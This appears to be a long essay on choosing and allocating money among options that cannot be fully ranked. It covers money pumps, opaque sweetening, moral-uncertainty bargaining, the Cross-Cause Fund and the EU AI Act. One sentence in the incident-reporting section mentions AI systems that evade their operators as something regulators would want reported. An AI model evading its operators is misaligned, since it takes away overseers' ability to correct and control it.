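A single best guess would at least let the funder choose between the nets and the AI project. A funder who guesses that the project cuts each person's risk by one in 500,000 expects it to save 16,000 living people and should fund it. One who guesses one in 10 million expects it to save 800 and should buy the nets, unless counting future people changes the choice. Both can look for evidence about which guess is closer, and they have some hope of finding it for deaths expected within 20 years.

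## How to choose between unranked options

A funder who won't settle on a single best guess about probabilities or moral weights still has to spend the money. If their ranking is partial, they may have to choose between unranked options.

### Two rules

Sen's rule, called maximality, permits any option that no other available option beats. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is best or tied for best on at least one admissible set of weights. Of the three projects that would prevent different numbers of deaths and rights violations, both rules permit either A or B, since each is best on some admissible sets of weights, and exclude C, since A beats it on all of them.

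The rules can disagree when a compromise is available. Suppose again that a violation is between a thousandth and a hundredth as bad as a death, and that the funder has three new projects to choose from:

| Project | Deaths prevented | Violations prevented | Total at 1/1,000 | Total at 1/200 | Total at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 0 | 4,000 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
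| F | 8 | 1,800 | 9.8 | 17 | 26 |

F beats E at low weights and D at high weights, so neither D nor E beats F throughout the range, and maximality permits F. But F is not the best of the three at any weight, so Levi's rule excludes it.

Thornley's case of the three safeguards provides a good argument for Levi's rule here. Tossing a coin between D and E would prevent 10 deaths and 2,000 violations in expectation, which is more of both than F prevents. But F is the safest choice for a funder who fears getting the weight badly wrong. Whatever the right weight is, F falls short of the best project by the equivalent of at most 14 deaths, while E can fall short by 16 and D by 20. A funder who cares about the actual outcome of the toss, and not only the average, could reasonably pick F.

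Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes another rule, Strong Maximality, and argues that it captures rational choice better than the familiar ones. But many choices are between only two options, and in those cases Levi's rule and maximality give the same result.

### Swapping A for B and B for C

Suppose the funder has committed its money to A. In January someone proposes B. A and B are unranked, so the funder may switch, and does. In June someone proposes C, which is unranked with B, so the funder may switch again, and does. Both rules permitted each switch, but the funder now has C, which prevents two fewer deaths and 500 fewer violations than A. A change of staff between January and June would be enough to cause this, even if nobody were scheming.

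Philosophers usually discuss such sequences as money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a money-pump argument as one in which someone with a certain pattern of preferences ends up paying for what they could have kept for free, although they knew every offer in advance. The conclusion is that the preferences are irrational. A similar argument applies to people who use a range of probabilities. Suppose one bet wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim's probability is anywhere from 20 to 80 percent may turn down each bet in turn and so miss a guaranteed gain of $5. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues from repeated choices that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities.

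Gustafsson admits that the simple swap from A to B to C is a weak argument against gaps in a ranking. Nothing forces the funder to take the second step, and someone trying to exploit it might only end up trading B for A. A careful funder might also refuse the first swap, because going on could leave it with something worse than A and nothing it could end up with is better than A. So he builds a case in which this kind of caution is what causes the loss. Someone holds A and knows that the following offers will come, each only if they refuse the one before:

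1. Pay $1 and keep A for good.
2. Pay $2 and keep A for good.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

Anyone who refuses all four keeps A for free. Suppose A and B are so hard to compare that a dollar or two doesn't put either ahead. Gustafsson works backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, the person may accept or refuse, since A is unranked with B minus $1.
- So refusing the third offer might lead to B minus $1, and can't lead to anything better than B. They should accept it.
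- The second offer is therefore really a choice between A minus $2 and B, and they may take either.
- So refusing the first offer might lead to A minus $2, and can't lead to anything better than A minus $1. They should pay the dollar.

The person pays to keep something that was free. The argument relies heavily on the principle that you shouldn't go on to a further choice if it might leave you worse off than stopping and can't leave you better off. This seems sensible for someone who doesn't know what they will do later, but Gustafsson applies it even to someone who is certain that they will choose well. He reasons that if you went on and ended up worse off, you must have made a mistake. The last choice was between unranked options, so it wasn't the mistake, and the mistake must have been going on at all. He also thinks that whether going on was a mistake can't depend on what you do afterwards.

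This is hard to accept. If I know I will refuse a bad offer next week, paying someone to withdraw it today protects me from nothing. Gustafsson's reasoning gives a possible bad choice the same weight whether or not there is any risk that I will make it.

### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a simple solution, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. A funder that gave up A for B would then refuse C. In the four-offer case, someone who refused B at the third offer can't accept B minus $1 at the fourth, so they keep A. Thornley writes about whether advanced AI systems would have to behave as if they maximized expected value, but people and institutions can follow the same policy.

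Thornley argues that this policy never makes you choose an option you think is worse, provided "better than" is transitive and you know what offers are coming. Suppose you turn down X, and must then choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy tells you to choose Z. You would object only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and since you knew that both remaining options were worse than X, you would have taken X when it was offered.

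The proviso about foresight matters for real budgets. Suppose the funder gives up A for B, B unexpectedly collapses, and only C and something still worse are left. The policy forbids both because they are worse than A. The funder should make an exception and fund C, because it didn't know B might collapse when it gave up A.

Gustafsson objects that the past shouldn't matter. Suppose two funders both have B and are offered C, but only one of them ever had A. He sees no reason why that one should have to refuse C, since A is gone and the chance to keep it is a sunk cost. He objects in the same way to planning ahead and then keeping to the plan. If you now prefer to depart from the plan, he thinks it is irrational to follow it, and if you have to change your preferences to follow it, that suggests the original preferences were flawed. If you have no preference either way, you can keep to the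 plan without acting against your preferences, but Gustafsson still sees nothing irrational in departing from it.

He may be right that the funder with the longer history could take C without being irrational at that moment. But it could also stay with B, which doesn't require it to do anything it thinks worse. Since the funder can foresee that careless switching may lead to more deaths, it has a good reason to decide beforehand not to switch carelessly, and no reason to go back on this later. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal rule of this sort, which compares whole plans and is meant to ensure that someone with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also concludes, from a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari, that people with incomplete preferences can be rational over time. It suggests that the link between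 what we prefer and what we may choose is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

The remaining reply is to fill in the gaps in the ranking. If the funder fixed the weight of a violation at 1/500 of a death, A would rank first, and the funder would never switch away from it. Gustafsson thinks rational people must have complete preferences. They need only a method that would rank any two things when they came to compare them, and don't have to have ranked every pair already, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

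But any fixed weight would prevent the loss, including 1/1,000, which puts B first. So the money pump gives the funder a reason to choose some weight, but not 1/500 in particular. The funder can prevent the same loss without pretending to know the weight by turning down anything worse than an option already passed up. A fixed weight does have a practical advantage in a large government, where the office that considers C may never have heard of A. An official figure coordinates people who don't know each other's past decisions, much as the US Department of Transportation's value for a life does.

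*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) and *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody, 2019) both treat money-pump arguments against gaps in a ranking as weaker than those against cycles. Francis and Gustafsson point out that the arguments against gaps need more assumptions. So a partial ranking is easier to defend against money pumps than a cyclic one, at least if its user keeps a record of the options they have turned down.

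### A dollar in one of two boxes

Chance raises a different problem. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who has no preference between two things and would still have none if either became slightly better. Suppose you feel this way about a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the left box. You may take one box.

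| Box | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Right | Album | Egg |

Under Hare's theory, prospectism, you must take the left box. Each box gives you an even chance of each prize, and only the left one has a dollar in it. Prospectism fills the gaps in your preferences in every coherent way and works out the expected value of each option every time. You may choose an option if it comes out best at least once. The right box never does, because however you fill in the gaps, the left box is worth half an egg plus half an album plus a dollar, and the right box is worth a dollar less. Prospectism is close to Levi's rule and has the same weakness about repeated choice, because the swaps from A to B to C involve no coin. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, uses a money pump to argue against it.

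Another argument for taking the dollar doesn't require you to fill in any gaps. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as high a chance of doing at least as well as each possible outcome, and a higher chance for some outcome. This is the sense of better prospects used for the artist and the banker. Both boxes give you a 50 percent chance of something at least as good as the egg, and the same chance of something at least as good as the album. But only the left box gives you any chance of something at least as good as the egg with a dollar. Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that we should compare lotteries this way even when some of their outcomes can't be compared.

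The opposing argument is that you already know you wouldn't prefer the left box if you could look inside both. If the coin landed heads, the left box holds an egg and a dollar, and the right box holds an album. If it landed tails, the left box holds an album and a dollar, and the right box holds an egg. You have no preference in either case, so the argument concludes that you don't have to prefer the left box just because you can't look.

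Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, uses reasoning of this kind against every theory published by then that represents someone's values by a set of functions. In the end we care about the value we actually get, and you can be certain that the left box doesn't contain more of it. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend a similar principle. Doody's version is the Never Worse Principle, on which you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse than it.

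### Why you should take the dollar

Francis and Gustafsson answer that you can't always adopt the attitudes your better-informed self would have. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if a coin lands heads and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. You know that you will prefer one ticket once the coin lands, but it's still reasonable to be indifferent between them now. Anyone who thinks you should share your informed self's lack of a preference, but not its lack of indifference, has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

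They also think the dollar can matter. Suppose the prizes are careers, with law better paid and poetry more fulfilling. Choosing the lottery with an extra dollar of salary loses some fulfilment if the coin lands one way and gains the same amount if it lands the other way, so fulfilment doesn't favor either lottery. The same goes for the difference in pay between the two careers. Only the extra dollar is left. It isn't enough to settle a direct choice between law and poetry, but here nothing else has to be weighed against it.

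In another of their examples, a job offers a choice of two packages. One is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and days off in proportion to their amount, you should prefer the fixed package, even if you don't prefer it to either possible outcome of the other. This is also a counterexample to Negative Dominance, one of the two principles that conflicted in the case of the artist and the banker.

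A tempting way to defend the right box is to say that only the states in which you prefer one outcome should count, and that the others are neutral. Francis and Gustafsson show where this leads with three lotteries over three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| H | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| J | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

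G beats H in state 1, and the other two states are neutral, so G is better than H. By the same reasoning, H is better than J, and J is better than G. Yet all three lotteries offer the same prizes with the same chances. Bader tried a similar argument, but Francis and Gustafsson found that his published example doesn't quite produce a cycle. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden traces a related mistake to treating "not worse" as "at least as good", which produces cycles when things can be on a par. Hedden thinks several influential arguments about choice under parity and uncertainty depend on this mistake.

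You can avoid the cycle by claiming only that you *may* take the right box, so Francis and Gustafsson need a direct argument for the left one. It uses a third prize, poison, which is worse than the egg and the album in every way, and four lotteries over equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Egg | Album | Poison |
| L | Poison | Album | Egg |
| M | Album | Poison | Egg |
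| N | Album | Egg | Poison |

1. It doesn't matter which of two equally likely states gives you the egg and which gives you the poison. The same is true of the album and the poison.
2. If two lotteries give the same prize in some state, you can ignore that state when you compare them.
3. K and L differ only in a swap of egg and poison, L and M in a swap of poison and album, and M and N in a swap of poison and egg. So all four are equally good.
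4. K and N both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. What remains is a swap of egg and album, so that swap doesn't matter either.
5. So without its dollar, the left box would be exactly as good as the right one. With the dollar, it is better.

Someone could reject the first step, but they would be giving up ordinary reasoning about chances even where the prizes are as easy to compare as an egg and poison. The second step is more controversial, because many people violate it in well-known experiments with gambles. Still, the argument seems stronger than the principle that you shouldn't prefer a box if you wouldn't prefer it after looking inside. That principle is appealing, but Doody shows in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that several constraints of this sort, each plausible by itself, can't all hold together, so any theory for people with gaps in their preferences will have to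 give up something that looked obvious.

Suppose a funder can't rank projects A and B. It can give to one of two agencies, and an election that is equally likely to go either way will decide which agency carries out A and which carries out B. If one agency would also prevent one extra death whichever project it gets, the funder should choose that agency, because being unable to rank A and B is no reason to ignore the extra life.

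A small change in the odds can undo this result, though. If the coin in Hare's case had a 51 percent chance of landing heads, the left box would give you a 49 percent chance of an album and the right box a 51 percent chance, so neither would stochastically dominate the other. Prospectism would still require the left box if the album couldn't reasonably be worth $50 more than the egg, since the dollar has to make up for a two-percentage-point difference in the chance of getting the album. For prizes this hard to compare, a $50 difference is probably well within the reasonable range, in which case you may take either box. Agencies rarely have perfectly matched chances, so a small bonus will often leave the choice open.

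### Committing for yourself and for others

When options are open in this way, you could toss a coin. Chang thinks you can do something better if they are on a par. If the facts about careers in law and music don't give you more reason to choose one than the other, you can still commit yourself to music. Your commitment then gives you a new reason to practice, and to turn down a slightly better offer from a law firm. Chang contrasts this with drifting, when someone takes the job that is easiest to get without committing to it.

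An obvious worry about Chang's view is that people can't create reasons just by willing them. If they could, a funder could make C a good choice by committing to it. Chang's view avoids this result because a commitment can settle a choice only when the other reasons don't, and here they favor A over C. Commitment would also have prevented the slide to C, which happened because the funder was drifting. If the funder had moved from A to B because it was committed to saving lives, it would have refused C, which prevents four fewer deaths than B, and if it had been committed to protecting rights, it would have stayed with A.

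It is much less clear that a public body may do this. Someone who commits to music bears most of the loss from giving up law. A regulator that commits to saving lives, and so chooses B, leaves 1,900 people to suffer violations that A would have prevented. They can ask why the regulator's commitment should decide what happens to them, when by its own account there was no better reason to choose B. The regulator can't reply that it had to choose somebody, because that would justify choosing A equally well.

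A better reply is that the people affected, or their representatives, made the commitment. An elected legislature can decide that its country will put saving lives ahead of preventing rights violations in close cases, much as it sets budgets for defense and the arts. Citizens who disagree can campaign to change the decision. A panel of experts has no such authority. The 272 people in the Delphi study could tell a government how likely each harm was, but if they had ranked a coup above a pandemic because of their personal commitments, the government would have had no reason to adopt that ranking. A private foundation has more freedom because it spends its own money, but the people its choices affect have even less say than voters do.

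This defense works only if the body admits that it is making a commitment. If a ministry presents B as the option that the evidence favors, it hides a decision that citizens are entitled to contest. A legislature's commitment also isn't shared by people who can't vote, such as foreigners, children and those not yet born. For them, a lottery between A and B might be fairer, because it doesn't favor anybody's values. But the ministry should hold the lottery once and keep to the result, because a new lottery every year between the current project and the latest proposal could take it from A to B to C.

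## How to divide money and effort among unranked causes

Most funders can split their money, although the rules for single choices assume that they must pick one option. Project D would prevent 20 deaths, project E would prevent 4,000 rights violations, and project F is a compromise between them. If half the money achieves half the result in both D and E, a funder who splits the money equally between them is sure to prevent 10 deaths and 2,000 violations, which a coin toss would achieve only on average. The split is also safer than F because, over the same range of weights, it falls short of the best project by the equivalent of at most 10 deaths, compared with 14 for F.

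Even a funder with a complete ranking often has a reason to spread its money, because the first grants in a field usually go to the best projects. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) once guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose ten causes follow this pattern, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a modest grant to an ordinary cause does one unit of good, giving one such grant to each cause does 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving all the money to the best cause does 2 × 5 = 10.

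If the pattern holds at every scale, the ideal division gives the best cause 53 percent and each of the others about 5 percent, which produces 15.7 units. But if the best cause were a hundred times as good as the others, it should get 99 percent. So diminishing returns justify spreading money among roughly comparable causes, but not among causes that differ enormously.

### Worldview diversification

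Some causes may do far more good per dollar than others, depending on your values. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky compared malaria nets, which saved a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns that spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. The two are unlikely to do similar amounts of good for the same money. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Per dollar, the campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and none if hens don't matter morally.

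Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. These can include beliefs about facts, values and how to handle uncertainty. Open Philanthropy practiced worldview diversification, which means "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible." The shares don't have to be equal, and Karnofsky's essay gives no formula for setting them.

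Karnofsky argues that the funder might be wrong about which worldview is best, and that after allowing for this, the plausible ones look roughly comparable. He also gives an argument that doesn't require comparing them. Before knowing who will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. If ten times as much money does only twice as much good, a rich person who gives away nine tenths of their budget this way loses only half of the good they could have done by their own values, while the others gain a great deal.

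This is an attractive argument for sharing, but nobody made the agreement, and the shares depend on whom we imagine taking part. Karnofsky's practical argument is easier to accept. A funder that employs specialists in several fields can quickly move money between those fields if it changes its mind.

In a later update, Open Philanthropy expected to put around 10 percent of its available capital into "straightforward charity", such as the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The organization has since changed its name and now groups its grants into field-specific funds that other donors can join.

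### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organization, launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May to divide donations among eight other funds by calculation. Two of these work on global health, three on animal welfare, and one each on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000 in the fund's first round.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the calculation roughly like this:

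1. Simulate how much good each fund does per dollar, in units that suit its work, such as years of human life or of chicken suffering.
2. Define several worldviews, each with its own weights for people, animals and future years and its own attitude to risk, and give each a credence, meaning a degree of confidence.
3. Score every fund under every worldview.
4. Divide an assumed budget of $200 million among the funds, $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score as it receives more.

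The last step needs a method for combining worldviews that disagree. The team launched with fourteen worldviews and nine methods. It now averages the results of six methods, giving more weight to those it trusts more.

A walkthrough, Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, shows how much the choice of method can matter. It uses two worldviews that ignore animals and put the same weights on human lives, but treat risk differently. The risk-neutral one takes the average of all the simulations. The upside-skeptical one gives little or no weight to most of the best 2.5 percent of them. These are some of the scores:

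| Fund | Risk-neutral | Upside-skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral scores for biosecurity and AI are huge because they include benefits to people more than 500 years from now, even though those benefits count for only a tenth of their value. Their skeptical scores are negative because that worldview discounts the best simulations but not the worst, in which a fund's work backfires. GiveWell's score barely changes between the two worldviews.

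Suppose you have $10 million and put 80 percent credence in the skeptical worldview and 20 percent in the risk-neutral one. If you split the money between the worldviews in proportion to your credence in each, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. If you instead average each option's scores, weighted by credence, and fund the option with the highest average, Sentinel Bio gets everything. Philosophers call this second method maximizing expected choiceworthiness. With these scores, Sentinel Bio would still get everything if your credence in the risk-neutral worldview were 5 percent, but not if it were 4 percent.

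The fund limits this effect by using several methods and by including five worldviews, with a combined credence of 30 percent, that ignore everything more than 100 years away. But the team chose those worldviews and credences too. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, tested an earlier program, Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*. With the moral views and the facts held fixed, global health, animals or catastrophic risks could each receive at least 75 percent of the money, depending on the method. Under one voting method, adding a single pest control project also changed the results substantially. Rethink Priorities promises a detailed sensitivity analysis for the new fund in its *Frequently asked questions* but gives no results there.

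### Objections to the fund's split

In a comment under Rethink Priorities' announcement, a reader doubted that 46 percent of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world. Rethink Priorities attributes the large share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping them, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis, who heads the organization, replied that the model already cut the effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40 percent, a figure he chose after informally asking several people. Even a 90 percent cut would not move much more money to AI, partly because many of the worldviews are averse to work with a low chance of success. Rethink Priorities is less confident in the split of catastrophic-risk money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons than in the rest of the allocation.

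Nick Laing, another commenter, worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that this could influence hundreds of small judgments. Davis answered that Laing had misidentified the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. Davis also doubted that any organization in effective altruism, the movement the fund comes from, is unbiased on this question, and said this was a reason to publish the assumptions so that critics could point to particular mistakes.

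After Vasco Grilo asked about the estimate for cage-free campaigns, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities found that its upper limit should have been 29 hens per dollar, not 22. Duffy also explained that the team had reduced the figure from one of the estimate's two sources by 70 percent, a rough guess, because new money probably does less good than past money did.

Omissions from a model are harder to fix. Grilo pointed out that the simplified donor quiz lets people say that animals don't matter at all, or that a shrimp matters a thousandth as much as a person, but nothing in between. Someone who went by neuron count would say about a millionth. The quiz has an advanced mode for such views, but no setting will satisfy people who object to the model's basic method. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model adds up effects on different individuals and gives each option a single number, so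 it can only approximate moral theories that reject this. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches outweighs a death can choose weights that give similar results, but cannot enter the view itself.

### Shares, votes and bargains

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant use the term Proportionality for giving each moral view a share of the money equal to your credence in it. They find this intuitive but show that it can waste money. In one example, Jane is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, the two donations cancel out, even though malaria nets would be better than nothing on both views. A foundation that paid one group to speed up AI development and another to slow it down could have the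 same problem.

The solution is to have representatives of the different views bargain. Suppose Ruth and Omar represent two views and share a budget of 100 units, with 60 allotted to Ruth and 40 to Omar. Each counts one point for every unit spent on their own favorite project and none for units spent on the other's, so if each funds their favorite, Ruth gets 60 points and Omar gets 40. If a third project is worth 0.7 points per unit to both, spending the whole budget on it gives each 70 points, so both prefer it to the split.

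Ruth and Omar can gain even from a less attractive shared project. If it were worth only 0.55 points per unit to each of them, Ruth would get 55 points if they put everything into it, so she would refuse. But if each contributed 40 units and Ruth kept 20 for her favorite, she would get 20 + 0.55 × 80 = 64 points and Omar would get 44. In examples like this, both sides can gain whenever the project's per-unit values to them add up to more than 1.

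There are usually many possible deals, and a theory of bargaining has to select one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. For the project worth 0.7 to each, that product is

(Ruth's points − 60) × (Omar's points − 40).

Spending everything on the shared project gives 10 × 30 = 300. Moving about 5 units to Ruth's favorite raises the product to 305, because it makes the gains less unequal. Here is how the budget of 100 would be spent:

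| Procedure | Ruth's favorite | Omar's favorite | Shared project | Points for Ruth and Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Proportional shares | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 and 40 |
| Highest average score | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 and 70 |
| Nash bargaining | 5 | 0 | 95 | 71 and 67 |

Averaging the scores works well here only because Ruth's and Omar's points are on the same scale. If Omar thought ten times as much was at stake, his points would all be ten times as large, and his favorite would get the whole budget. Nash's solution would not change, because multiplying one side's points by ten multiplies every possible product by ten.

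The Nash solution depends on what happens if there is no deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues use proportional shares as the fallback. If the money would instead go unspent, the Nash solution puts all 100 units into the shared project, and Ruth loses the small advantage she had from controlling more of the budget.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This means Ruth's delegates can't simply outvote Omar's, as they could under majority rule, so they have a reason to compromise. If all the delegates agree to vote for the shared project, it is certain to win. This procedure also works for decisions that nobody can split, such as whether to push a man in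 front of a trolley, where Proportionality gives no answer.

### How many views are there?

The result of a vote can depend on how finely someone divides the views. Newberry and Ord describe a person who is 90 percent confident in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10 percent confident in egoism. If this person follows only the most probable theory, egoism wins with 10 percent, because each version of utilitarianism has 9 percent. Proportional shares and the parliament's lottery both avoid this problem. With proportional shares, if the ten versions recommend the same charity, that charity gets 90 percent of the money.

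Nash's simple formula can give a view more influence just because it is split into versions. Suppose Ruth's view splits into two versions that have 30 percent credence each and agree about every project. If each version has its own representative, Ruth's gain enters the product twice, and her favorite project's share rises from 5 units to 17. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who explored bargaining between moral theories in 2023 without endorsing it, used a version of Nash's solution that weights each theory's gains by its credence. Splitting a view then makes no difference as long as its total credence stays the same, which seems a good reason to prefer their version.

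Somebody still has to choose the credences. When one person is uncertain about morality, the representatives are imaginary, and that person decides how much each view counts and what happens if the views conflict. A foundation's staff often make these decisions for donors and for the people the money is meant to help. With a parliament, someone must also decide which options the delegates consider, because Ruth and Omar can't vote for a shared project that nobody has thought of.

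When the representatives are real people, they may also have a reason to mislead each other. If Ruth pretended that the shared project was worth only 0.65 to her, the Nash solution would give her favorite project 14 units instead of 5, and her true total would rise from 71 to 74. A team that uses bargaining to divide its budget should therefore be wary of letting each department report how much it values the others' projects.

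### AI measures for two camps

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied a similar idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They argued that people worried about near-term harms and people worried about long-term ones could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different views. They called this an incompletely theorized agreement, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on the deeper reasons.

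Incident reporting is a promising way to serve several causes at once. People worried about discrimination want to know when hiring systems reject applicants unfairly, and those worried about loss of control want to know when an AI system evades its operators. A single office could collect both kinds of report with the same staff, database and legal powers to demand information. The case for outside audits is weaker. Testing a hiring system for bias reveals little about whether a more advanced system could help someone build a weapon, so the two audits may share little except a law that gives auditors access.

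The details of the law determine whether both camps gain. Suppose it requires reports only about products already on sale. If the near-term camp values each unit spent on the office at 0.8 and the long-term camp values it at 0.1, the values add up to less than 1, and the long-term camp would do better to spend its money elsewhere. If companies also had to report dangerous behavior in their internal tests, the long-term camp's value might rise to 0.5, and both camps could gain from a deal. These numbers are invented, and finding real ones would take much of the work that goes into a ranking.

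An agreement of this kind can also break down later. Once the office has more reports than its investigators can handle, its staff must decide whether to investigate a hundred unfair rejections or one evasive AI system first, and the two camps' reasons support different choices. The camps could put off that dispute by agreeing in advance on how to divide the investigators' time.

### Limits and tiers

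Another way to avoid a full ranking is to limit each cause's share. A foundation might promise every plausible cause at least 10 percent of its budget and allow none more than half. This simple rule prevents one worldview from determining the whole budget, but the result depends heavily on how the staff count causes. If they count AI misuse and loss of control as separate causes, AI's guaranteed share doubles. A minimum can also waste money if a cause runs out of good projects, so the foundation should at least be able to save the money for later.

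Laws often sort harms into broad tiers instead. The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on systems for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and critical infrastructure. It mostly requires transparency from chatbots and leaves many other systems unregulated. The legislators did not have to decide whether unfair exam grading is worse than unfair credit scoring, because both are in the same tier.

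The Act also defines a "serious incident" without putting different harms on one scale. Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems and developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report such incidents. Both camps can therefore get some of what they want from the same law without agreeing on how to weigh rights violations against deaths.

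The Act came into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

Tiers can be wasteful because they treat unequal dangers alike. A hiring system that a small firm uses twice a year can face many of the same duties as one that screens millions of people. Duties also change abruptly at the boundary between tiers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so duties that apply to a model just above that line may not apply to a nearly identical one just below it. Regulators can reduce this problem by making exceptions, and the Act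 lets the Commission designate models below the line, but every exception requires another judgment about how serious a risk is.

The Act's tiers have one clear advantage over a foundation's credences: elected politicians helped set them and can change them. But an inspector can learn from the tiers only that hiring systems and power grids both need attention. An agency that can carry out fifty inspections a year still has to decide how to divide them between the two.
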